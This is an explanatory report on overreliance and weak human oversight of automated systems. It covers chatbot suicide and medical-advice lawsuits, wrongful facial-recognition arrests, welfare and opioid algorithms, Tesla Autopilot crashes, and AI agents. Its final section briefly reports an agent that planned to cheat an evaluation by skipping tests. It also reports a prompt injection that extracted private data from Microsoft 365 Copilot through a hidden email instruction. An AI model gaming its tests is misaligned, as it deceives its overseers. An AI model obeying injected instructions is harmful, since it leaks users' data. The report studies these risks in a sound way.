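In the Raine case, OpenAI blames how the chatbot was used. The plaintiffs blame how OpenAI built it, but overreliance is part of their argument too. Lawyers for seven of the other plaintiffs warned of relationships with chatbots marked by "overreliance, role confusion" and the reinforcement of vulnerable thoughts when they asked the San Francisco court to coordinate the cases. They blamed features such as a memory for intimate details, human-like expressions of empathy, constant availability and sycophancy. On this view, overreliance is a harm caused by the design rather than a mistake by the user.

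OpenAI's answer also called Adam's use "unforeseeable". The word matters legally because American courts often hold manufacturers responsible for misuse they should have foreseen. The claim is hard to defend for a general-purpose chatbot that invites people to type whatever is on their minds, particularly when the company's own terms forbid asking about suicide, which suggests that it expected users to ask. OpenAI could reply that it foresaw such questions and dealt with them by directing people to help.

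A second dispute is over what users are entitled to expect. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raines argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. Under that test, the expectation that starts overreliance can also count against the developer. If ordinary people wrongly expect a chatbot to handle a crisis safely because it is fluent and kind, its failure to do so is evidence of a defect.

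The test applies only if ChatGPT is a product in the legal sense. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) describes a ruling in which a court treated another mass-market chatbot app as a product, at least when deciding whether the claim could proceed. But *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI told a Florida federal court, in three suits over a mass shooting, that ChatGPT can't be considered a product.

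The plaintiffs' most concrete argument is that OpenAI could have done more because it already does more elsewhere. Wan's parents point to the company's published rules for its models, which do not let users override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text but give less authority to the guidance against regulated medical advice. Their complaint says, "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". The Raines make a similar comparison between copyright and self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

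The comparison shows that firm limits are possible, but it doesn't show where to set them. A ban on all advice about prescriptions would stop a chatbot from designing a plan to quit an epilepsy drug. It could also stop the chatbot from explaining a drug leaflet or warning someone that quitting suddenly is dangerous. A narrower rule against writing dosing schedules would block much less useful help, though a determined user might get around it by asking for one step at a time.

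Overreliance and defective design can both contribute to an incident, and their relative importance varies by case. The man with bromism seems to have brought his own theory and asked for a missing piece, so the complaint about design may be only that the chatbot gave no warning and asked no follow-up question. Wan's case, as alleged, involves both a wrong answer that she acted on and a design that kept reassuring her. The Raine case fits the usual picture of overreliance least well, because encouragement can do harm without stating anything false. If Adam overrelied, it was by depending on a chatbot for crisis support that it could not dependably give. A 16-year-old in crisis is poorly placed to judge this, so much of the responsibility for limiting the risk falls on the company.

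### Claims about reliability

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and Nebraska, filed separate but closely coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Their main charge is that the company told customers its products were safe when they were harmful. They also say it falsely presented them as generally "trustworthy and reliable", Bernard and Hendrix report. The states' examples include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and poor tax advice. Florida had filed a similar suit in June, so courts in nine states may consider many of the same questions.

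These are also allegations. OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT concerns one user and one death, while a false advertising claim concerns what the company told everyone. A user who believed the advertising and relied on the product would be using it as advertised.

Tax advice also shows that the danger depends on the setting. A taxpayer can compare a chatbot's answer with official guidance before filing, and can often correct a mistake later and pay a penalty. Someone who stops taking a seizure drug may suffer irreversible harm before anyone can correct the mistake.

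### Compared with no advice

Lawsuits and case reports are a poor guide to whether chatbots do more harm than good, because they record only the harm. Suppose that, of the people who ask ChatGPT about their health each week, one in a million came to serious harm and another one in a million went to hospital in time because of its answer. Each group would contain 300 people a week. The number harmed would be far higher than the number of known cases, and few of those helped would have reason to tell a court or a medical journal. Bean and colleagues mention reports of patients who used language models to diagnose themselves successfully, including a 2023 newspaper story about a child whose chronic pain 17 doctors had failed to explain. These reports show that chatbots can help, but they don't establish how often that happens.

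The experiment is more useful here because it had a comparison group. Its control group still had advice, since most people could search the internet or draw on what they knew. Compared with that group, people who used the 2024 chatbots made about equally good decisions about seeking care and were worse at naming the possible causes. The result can't be extended to people who would struggle to search, who don't read the language of most health websites, or who would otherwise do nothing.

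The alternatives to relying on the chatbot were very different in the individual cases. The man with bromism would have been better off with ordinary salt, so getting no advice would have been safer than following the advice he seems to have taken. Wan had a neurologist, and the realistic alternative to ChatGPT's plan was to keep taking the drug or to ask the neurologist about it. Adam Raine's alternative is in dispute. His parents say the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in them, while OpenAI says he told the chatbot that he had reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him.

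The main argument for chatbots that offer emotional support is that they are accessible, and their makers generally present them as a supplement to therapy for people who might otherwise have none. Regulators in several places have begun to treat some of these products as medical devices. A lonely person at night may well be better off with a chatbot that responds and gives the number of a crisis line than with no one to talk to. But that benefit depends on the person calling the number, and the plaintiffs' central complaint is that ChatGPT's design encouraged people to keep chatting instead.

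## Police, welfare and insurance decisions about people who cannot check the system

Bowen Wan could read what ChatGPT told her, but when police arrest a man because face-recognition software has matched him to a picture of a suspect, he usually cannot see the match and may never learn that there was one. A patient whose doctor follows a computer's risk score is in a similar position, and so is a disabled person whose hours of home care depend on an algorithm. The official or employee who relies on the system may have little to gain from checking it, because its mistakes harm somebody else.

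People also cannot challenge a facial recognition match they don't know about. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) drew on records that police departments in 15 states provided, covering more than 1,000 investigations that used the software over four years. Hundreds of Americans had faced arrest after a match, and many of them never knew about the match.

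### From a shop camera to an arrest in Detroit

In January 2020, Detroit police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams after a false facial recognition match. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation that helped him sue the city, describes the arrest in *Williams v. City of Detroit* as the first publicly reported case of its kind. Most of the details below come from its *First Amended Complaint* (2023). They are one side's allegations, but city officials admitted several of the most important ones at a public meeting in July 2020.

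In October 2018 a man stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The store's camera recorded him in poor light, with a hat hiding part of his face, and he never looked directly at it. In March 2019 a detective sent off a still from the video, and the Michigan State Police ran a face-recognition search on it. Such software turns a face into a numerical code and searches a database for the most similar codes. It typically produces a ranked list of candidates, which may not include the right person.

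The state police sent back one name, Williams, based on the photo from his expired driving licence. They also had his current licence photo, but the search had not picked it out as a likely match, which should have raised doubts. Their report carried a prominent warning that the match was only a lead, not probable cause, the level of evidence police need for an arrest. It left out the software's confidence score and the other candidates, and Detroit's detectives did not ask for them.

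Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May 2019. He tried to show photos to people who had been in the store, but none took part. In July he showed six photos, including one of Williams, to a security contractor who had not been there and had only watched the same video. Another detective had told her that face recognition had already produced a match. She compared the photos with a still from the video and picked Williams.

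Bussa requested an arrest warrant the same day, without mentioning that the contractor had not witnessed the theft. A sergeant with no experience of investigations signed the request because none of Bussa's usual supervisors was in the office. Prosecutors approved the request and a magistrate issued the warrant. Bussa had not sent the video to the prosecutors or the magistrate.

Officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. When he held the picture of the thief up to his face, the officers questioning him realised he was a different man. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest.

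Nobody had checked where Williams was at the time of the theft, when he was driving home from work, outside Detroit. The police also had a number plate from other thefts that Bussa linked to the same thief, and it had no connection to Williams. James Craig, the police chief at the time, called the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work".

Four people, including Bussa, approved the arrest after the software produced its match. Their reviews were not independent, because the sergeant, the prosecutors and the magistrate all relied on what Bussa had written. If four reviewers each had an independent 50 percent chance of catching an error, only about 6 percent of errors would get past all of them.

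### Why a lineup does not confirm a match

A photo lineup is a poor check on a facial recognition match. The software picks people who resemble the person on camera, so a witness is likely to notice the same resemblance in an innocent man. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) quotes a further objection from a later ACLU lawsuit, that police choose the other photos for their similarity to the man they already suspect, not to the actual culprit.

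Suppose, using invented numbers, that a match has a 20 percent chance of being right, and that a witness picks a guilty suspect from a lineup 60 percent of the time. If the witness would pick an innocent suspect only one time in six, as by chance, an identification raises the probability of guilt from 20 to 47 percent. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike half the time, it rises only to 23 percent. A record showing that the suspect was at work at the time of the crime is much better evidence, because it doesn't depend on his face.

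Larger databases contain more lookalikes. If one person in a million looks enough like the culprit to fool the software, a database of 30 million people will contain about 30 such people, even if the culprit is not in it. A Florida system that held tens of millions of photos at its peak flagged Robert Dillon as a possible match for a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* quotes Dillon's complaint, which says he lived more than 300 miles away and that officers "built a case to confirm" the match.

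Face recognition software in Jacksonville, Florida, flagged Jalil Richardson, who lived 400 miles away, as an "85 percent match" for a man selling a stolen car. Such a score measures the similarity between two pictures, as calculated by the software, not the probability of guilt. Richardson spent 86 days in jail, although time cards showed that he had been at work. The sheriff's office denied that face recognition had been the deciding factor, but Reason found that the only other investigative step anyone had identified was a photo lineup.

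In Reno, Nevada, a casino's facial recognition system identified Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name, including a driving licence with his photo, but a police officer suspected that he had an accomplice at the state's licensing department. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer phoned his sergeant, who told him to make the arrest so that fingerprints could settle the question. Fingerprints are a good independent check, but getting them meant that Killinger spent several hours in handcuffs. The officer later testified that the arrest should never have happened.

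### When the software is right

An accurate match can also lead to a wrongful arrest. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes how this happened to a supermarket assistant manager in Jacksonville, whom it calls Nick. Someone had taken photos of Nick from the internet and sent them to an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl. Face recognition led the police to Nick, who was the man in the photos but had not sent them.

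A judge signed the warrant and prosecutors pursued the case, although the police had done little other investigation. Nick spent a night in jail, had to live apart from his children, and lost $45,000 in wages and legal fees before prosecutors dropped the charges. Better face recognition would not have helped him, because the police needed evidence of who had sent the messages, such as the account or device they came from.

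The case of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, suggests that ordinary caution can be enough to keep an uncorroborated facial recognition match from leading to an arrest. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used false identities to steal from banks. They searched with a photo from a fake identity card, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which draws on Fox News. According to Lipps's lawsuit, police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match to her and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. Fargo's police went ahead, and Lipps spent more than five months in custody. The city has acknowledged errors in the investigation.

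### How many cases are known

The Washington Post knew of eight wrongful arrests in January 2025. The ACLU counted at least 14 in the spring of 2026 and 15 that June, and in September 2026 Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a police accountability group, put the number of known cases at 16 or more. These are minimum figures for the United States. The rise partly reflects better reporting, since some of the newly counted arrests are several years old.

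No one can calculate an error rate from these counts without knowing how many arrests followed a match and how many of those arrests were wrong. An innocent person who never hears about the match may blame a mistaken witness, and one who pleads guilty to get out of jail may never be counted.

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) looked at how police departments handled face recognition matches. Its reporters identified 75 departments that used the technology, and 40 of them shared records of cases that had led to arrests, Biometric Update reports. Only 23 departments kept enough detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the matches, and 15 of those had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. These figures show that the practice extends well beyond a few careless detectives. They don't show that 65 percent of arrests lacked such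 evidence, because one case was enough to put a department among the 15.

Slashdot's *Arrested by AI* reproduces part of the newspaper's tally of police failures in the eight wrongful arrests known at the time. Police relied on problematic witness statements in six cases, failed to collect key evidence in five, ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three and ignored contradictory evidence in two. Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police arrested in another of Bussa's cases, had tattoos covering his arms, while the man in the video had none.

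Race affects who bears the risk. In US government tests published in 2019, many algorithms produced far more false matches for African and East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones. The algorithms have changed since then, but a database search can still return a lookalike of any race, and a tired officer can mistake that person for the suspect.

### What changed in Detroit

Williams settled with Detroit in June 2024. The city paid him $300,000, according to White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, and did not admit liability. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) sets out the new rules, which a federal court can enforce for four years:

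- Police may not hold a lineup because of a match alone. They first need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime.
- A match and a lineup together are never enough for an arrest warrant. The detective must document the other evidence and get two supervisors to sign off.
- The lineup may not use the photo that the software picked. The witness must see one photo at a time, state how confident they are, and not hear about the match.
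- If anyone faces charges, prosecutors must receive forms that describe the quality of the original picture and how many other photos of the same person the search passed over.

The last rule would have drawn attention to Williams's current licence photo. The first two rules matter more, because they stop police from counting resemblance as two separate pieces of evidence.

Detroit's 2019 policy was weaker than the settlement. It treated a match as only a lead and required analysts and a supervisor to review it. Craig said he was convinced that this policy would have prevented Williams's arrest, but in February 2023, while it was in force, Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. The ACLU of Maryland notes that police had received a similar warning in most of the known cases. Such a warning lets officers decide how much corroboration is enough, whereas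 under the settlement a lineup is not enough.

Detroit's police now use face recognition much less. BridgeDetroit, a local news organisation, reports 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025. The 2025 figure is 91 percent lower than the 2023 figure, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. The department credits the policy changes it made under the settlement in August 2024, but the timing suggests they were not the only cause. Even if all 28 searches in 2024 came before August, the police were already searching at about half the 2023 rate. The police chief had announced tighter rules in August 2023, after Woodruff sued.

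Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead, compared with 60 percent of 115 searches in 2020. Analysts may have become stricter, or the pictures may have been worse. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) recorded no searches that broke policy in the first 25 days of that year, but the department was reporting on itself.

It is too early to say whether the rules make each search safer. Even without better checks, if one search in 200 led to a wrongful arrest, nine searches a year would lead to one about every 22 years. The settlement also required an audit of past warrants that relied on face recognition. The department says the audit is complete but had not supplied its findings when BridgeDetroit asked. The department also does not know how many arrests or convictions its searches have led to, so nobody can say how many crimes go unsolved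 because it now searches less.

A court ruling in Kentucky may have more effect on officers elsewhere. Alain Vizcay Osorio spent about two weeks in jail in January 2025 over a forged cheque, although he had been at work in Nebraska when someone tried to cash it. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that the detective credited the identification to investigative tools in a sworn complaint, without saying that one of them was face recognition. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

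The judge also refused, for now, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. The judge had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true, so the detective may still win. If the ruling stands, an officer who skips the check may have to pay some of the damages himself.

### Reviewers who seldom disagree

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, sorts incidents by how the harm came about. It describes three kinds of unintentional harm. In an AI failure, the system makes an error, malfunctions or gives biased results. In a failure of human oversight, the people supervising a system miss its errors or don't overrule it when they should. Integration harm happens when a system works as intended but does damage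 in the setting where people use it.

Hoffmann classifies wrongful face-recognition arrests as AI failures. That fits Williams's case, in which the software produced a false match, but not Nick's, in which it was right. She accepts that several mechanisms can contribute to one incident, and failed oversight seems to have played a large part in both arrests.

Her clearest example of failed oversight is a British visa scandal. Immigrants had to prove that they could speak English, and the company that ran one of the tests used voice-recognition software to look for people who had taken it for someone else. The software flagged 97 percent of recordings over three years. Two employees had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, which they did for more than half of the flagged tests. They classed the rest as questionable. The British government then cancelled thousands of visas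 and began deporting people.

A flag that applies to 97 percent of recordings is almost useless to a reviewer. If 20 percent of the candidates had cheated and the software caught all of them, a flagged candidate would have only a 20.6 percent chance of having cheated (0.20 divided by 0.97). Hoffmann suggests that automation bias and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer seen, influenced the reviewers. Someone reviewing one recording at a time might not notice that nearly all of them were flagged, but a manager who added up the flags could have seen this within a week.

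Reviewers may also lack the time to disagree. Suppose an employee must process 100 files in an eight-hour day. Accepting a recommendation takes her two minutes, but overturning one takes 20, because she must find evidence and write down her reasons. She can overturn at most 15 recommendations a day and still meet the target. If 30 are wrong, she will have to accept at least half of them, however good her judgment is.

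Disagreeing can also be risky for the reviewer. NarxCare gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of misusing opioids. Its maker says the score should only inform decisions. But many states require doctors to consult the program before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some, police can see the data without a warrant. Hoffmann reports that doctors afraid of losing their licences rely heavily on the score, and that some patients in severe pain struggle to get the medicine they need.

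A doctor who wrongly overrides a high score may face an investigation. If she follows a wrong score, the patient suffers, but the doctor probably hears nothing more about it. If wrongly overriding the score would be nine times as bad for her as wrongly following it, she is better off overriding it only when she is more than 90 percent sure that it is wrong. Training her to recognise bad scores will not help much while this threshold stays so high. A state could lower it by protecting doctors who record a good reason for overriding the score, or by also reviewing cases in which doctors refused treatment. Much of the harm comes from the laws around the tool, so a more accurate score would remove only part of it.

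### Care hours and emergency calls

In Arkansas, an algorithm set how many hours of home care disabled people would receive under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. It used their answers to a health questionnaire. Many people lost a large share of their hours even though their health and needs had not changed since the previous year. The software mishandled serious conditions, including diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated the hours of more than 19 percent of those in the programme.

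These patients could tell that something had gone wrong, unlike many people whom police arrest after a match. They complained, but neither the state agency nor its software supplier found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. The programme could have compared each new allocation with the previous year's and had a nurse review the largest cuts. That would have caught many of the errors without anyone needing to understand the code.

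Chicago police began using ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire, in 2016, and over the next six years its alerts sent officers out about 70 times a day. A 2024 evaluation found that after the police adopted it, officers responded more slowly to emergency calls and were less likely to arrest the perpetrator. Hoffmann counts this as integration harm, because it does not depend on the detectors making mistakes. A caller who waited longer for help could not have known that officers were answering a ShotSpotter alert.

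Hoffmann recommends that organisations using AI let people complain to a human reviewer, since few can afford to go to court. The reviewer would need access to information from outside the system and the power to change the decision. In Arkansas, a reviewer who ran the same questionnaire through the same software would have got the same wrong number of hours.

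## Vehicles and software agents that act before a person intervenes

People who delegate an action to an AI system, instead of asking it for advice, have no output to check before the action takes effect. They must watch the system work, notice when it goes wrong and take over in time. An agency can restore a patient's care hours once somebody finds an error in the allocation, even if the patient has suffered in the meantime, but a driver whose car is steering towards a parked fire engine has only a few seconds to notice and take over. Some AI agents leave even less time, because they can delete a file or send a payment faster than anyone can read what they are about to do.

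### The last seconds before a crash

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system, which means it steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it constantly and remains responsible.

To take over, a driver has to see the hazard, realise that the car is not going to avoid it, and brake or steer. At 62 mph (100 km/h), the car covers about 28 metres a second. With firm braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, it stops in about 55 metres, a distance it would otherwise cover in two seconds. So if a stationary obstacle comes into view *t* seconds ahead, the driver must start braking within *t* − 2 seconds to stop before reaching it.

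The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has estimated *t* for real crashes. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 109 crashes between 2018 and August 2022 in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path. The right-hand column below adds the calculation above, which is only a rough guide because speeds varied and some obstacles were moving.

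| Hazard in view before impact | Crashes | Time left to start braking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 8 seconds or more |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 3 to 8 seconds |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 0 to 3 seconds |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | None, but braking would soften the impact |

In more than half of these crashes, an attentive driver would have had at least three seconds to react. But in 82 percent of the 135 incidents for which NHTSA had data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. In July 2023 a Model Y travelling at highway speed in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a lorry that was turning across its path. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time.

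The car's alerts often came too late to help. TweakTown's *Damning report claims Tesla shuts off Autopilot right before a crash* quotes NHTSA's earlier analysis of 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles. In most of them, the collision warning sounded immediately before impact, and on average Autopilot shut off less than a second before impact. The system may have detected the obstacle very late, although the headline makes the shutoff sound like a trick. Either way, a driver who was relying on the handover had about half the distance needed to stop.

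These figures come only from crashes, so they leave out every occasion when a driver looked up and braked in time. Drivers without Autopilot also run into things they should have seen. The figures therefore show that supervision failed in these crashes, but not how often it fails or how much Autopilot adds to ordinary distraction.

### Controls that discouraged supervision

NHTSA's argument that Autopilot contributed to crashes rests partly on a comparison with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems. When a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted, and Autosteer then switched off. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and resumed lane-keeping afterwards. Having to overcome the resistance and then turn Autosteer back on gives drivers a reason not to steer by hand. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control,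 while other companies preferred words like "assist" and "team".

Tesla monitored whether drivers were engaged, and drivers in these crashes had met its criteria at the time. They still acted too late or not at all, so the monitoring was evidently a poor test of whether they were watching the road.

Sometimes the driver did not realise that the car had stopped steering itself. A push on the wheel could turn Autosteer off while the cruise control kept the car moving. NHTSA studied 55 such crashes in detail, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after Autosteer switched off. The failure to notice resembles the errors of omission in Skitka's flying experiment, except that these drivers may have turned Autosteer off themselves without realising it.

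When cars using Autosteer lost grip on wet or slippery roads, they usually left their lane almost at once. By then, closer attention might not have helped much. The driver's mistake was turning the system on, perhaps many minutes earlier, in conditions outside Tesla's recommendations.

### The recall and the inquiry into it

NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021 after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports that the agency set aside about half of them because it lacked data, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was unrelated to the investigation. The remaining 467 consisted of 211 frontal collisions, 145 crashes involving slippery roads and 111 that followed an accidental override of Autosteer. At least 13 of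 the crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and called the resulting misuse foreseeable.

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every car it had sold in the United States with Autosteer. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) acknowledges that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in some circumstances. It also says that Tesla acted voluntarily and did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update that, depending on the car's hardware, made visual alerts more prominent, simplified turning Autosteer on and off, and added checks on roads for which Tesla had not designed the feature. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to Autosteer.

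NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened an inquiry into the remedy the same day. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 further crashes of the same three kinds. Tesla said that part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and that drivers could easily reverse it. NHTSA also tested updated cars with the camera covered and found no difference between the updated and earlier software in when driver warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

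Twenty crashes in four and a half months is a much lower rate than before. In roughly the year to August 2023, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of these kinds, or about 17 a month. But Tesla sent out the update in stages, and crash reports can arrive late. Without knowing how many miles people drove on Autopilot with the new software, we can't say whether the remedy prevented any crashes. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that nearly 99 percent of the recalled cars had the update by January 2026, but that figure doesn't measure whether drivers now watch the road.

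A newer investigation also examines the timing of warnings, in the more capable system that Tesla calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating how the system performs in poor visibility, and it has recorded nine crashes, one of them fatal. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) moved to a full engineering analysis of whether the system can detect that its visibility has degraded and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond".

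Suppose a driver needs three seconds to look up, understand the problem and press the brake. At 62 mph, the warning must come five seconds before impact, when the obstacle is about 140 metres away. If fog limits the camera's view to 80 metres, a warning triggered by the obstacle will always come too late, so the system has to warn the driver about the fog itself.

### What Tesla's crash rates can show

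Tesla publishes the number of miles its cars travel, with and without Autopilot, for each crash that sets off an airbag or a similar explosive safety device. Unlike NHTSA's crash counts, these figures account for mileage, so they could show a large change in the rate of severe crashes after a software update, as long as people kept using Autopilot on the same kinds of road.

Tesla's crash data miss most minor crashes. NHTSA found that Tesla largely receives data only when a device such as an airbag goes off, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes that US police record. The data can also miss severe crashes if the car has no mobile signal or the crash breaks its antenna. A comparison of driving with and without Autopilot can still be valid if these gaps affect both equally. But comparing Tesla's airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes would make the cars look more than five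 times safer than they were.

The kind of road is a bigger problem, because Tesla designed Autosteer mainly for controlled-access highways. Suppose cars crash once per million miles on those highways and three times per million miles elsewhere, and Autopilot makes no difference to either rate. If 90 percent of Autopilot miles are on highways, compared with 30 percent of other miles, there will be 1.2 crashes per million miles with Autopilot and 2.4 without it, so Autopilot will seem to halve the risk.

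The rates also measure the car and driver together. When a driver grabs the wheel and prevents a collision, the miles count as crash-free miles on Autopilot. A system can therefore have a low crash rate even if drivers often have to intervene, and the rate is weak evidence of what happens when the driver looks away.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, where Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing. The crash killed Benavides and injured Angulo. Neither victim had agreed to rely on Autopilot or had any way to supervise it.

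McGee settled with the plaintiffs separately. Tesla told Fortune (2025) that a distracted driver had caused the crash and that it "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology." Juries had accepted this kind of argument before. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla.

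McGee admitted that he had not been driving safely, but he also testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that, because of this testimony, Judge Beth Bloom held that he was not automatically solely responsible. She let the jury consider whether Tesla had given adequate warnings, partly because drivers might struggle to find them in the manual on the car's touchscreen. She dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation.

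In August 2025 the jury assigned 33 percent of the blame to Tesla and the rest to McGee. Tesla owed $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, Electrek (2026) reports.

The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three more features. Geofencing would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road. A driver-facing camera would have detected that he was looking away. Automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane might have stopped the car even though he was not watching.

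*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, replies that none of these was standard in 2019, and that Florida law judges a product by what was technically possible when the company made it. It says no car of that year would have prevented the crash, because McGee was overriding the car's assistance by pressing the accelerator. It adds that braking for roadside obstacles would make cars brake for hazards that aren't there, and that manufacturers punished for leaving out safety features will introduce new ones more slowly.

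False braking is a real problem. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* reports that NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it from owners of Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y by May 2022. But false braking is not an objection to geofencing or to a camera that watches the driver. Tesla's later recall report says Autosteer was designed for controlled-access highways unless its city-streets feature was also on, so the company was familiar with the idea of limiting it by location. It is harder to say whether Tesla had to enforce that limit in 2019. McGee's use of the accelerator also makes his expectation less reasonable, though it doesn't show that he understood he had overridden the system.

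Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The plaintiffs argue that the jury heard enough evidence that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending in November, when Tesla again blamed McGee's recklessness and asked the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

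### Agents with access to a computer

A driver may have five seconds to prevent a crash, but an AI agent can delete a folder in less than a second, so watching the screen is a weak safeguard. People can do more by limiting what the agent can access or requiring it to ask before certain actions, and by restoring what it damaged afterwards.

Suppose an agent makes a destructive mistake in one session out of 1,000. If the person approving its actions stops half of these mistakes, and backups can repair 95 percent of the rest, lasting damage occurs in one session out of 40,000. Without backups, it occurs in one out of 2,000. But backups don't help if the agent can delete them too, and they can't reverse a sent email or a payment. Approval may also become a formality, as code review did for some changes at the company He and colleagues studied.

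An agent is harder to supervise when it lacks information about what is happening. Ezell and colleagues describe how a coding agent might leave a bug in place because the software connecting it to the computer does not pass on every error message. They also imagine a customer-service agent that normally looks up each person's orders but gives generic advice when the order system limits how often the agent can use it. A customer who had received accurate personal advice from the agent before might not notice the change. In a long task, an agent may build further steps on a mistake, and even a small error rate per step adds up.

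Stopping when something looks wrong is not always safe. IEEE Spectrum describes a Cruise robotaxi that braked in the middle of a left turn in June 2022 because it had misjudged where an oncoming car was going. The other car hit it, and people in both were injured. A software agent that stops halfway through moving customer records could similarly leave some of them in neither the old system nor the new one. Before people rely on a stop button, they need to know what state it will leave the system in.

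### Excess delegation and exceeded authority

Excess delegation means giving an agent authority that it cannot handle reliably. An agent exceeds its authority when it does something that its user's instructions or permissions do not allow. These problems require different evidence because excess delegation depends on what authority the user granted, while exceeding authority depends on what the agent did with it.

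A driver who turns on Autosteer on a wet road has delegated too much, even if the car does only what he asked. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent that planned to cheat in an evaluation by skipping the tests its code was supposed to pass. Giving a coding agent a coding task did not delegate too much, but the agent planned to do something no one had asked for.

An agent's access can be risky even when the user's instructions are harmless. Security testers showed that they could extract private information from Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent by hiding instructions in an email. The user had not authorised the agent to reveal anything and did not know that it had. The simulated attack worked because the agent could read messages from strangers and the user's private data. An assistant that handles email needs some access to both, so the user could not have removed the risk just by being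 more careful.

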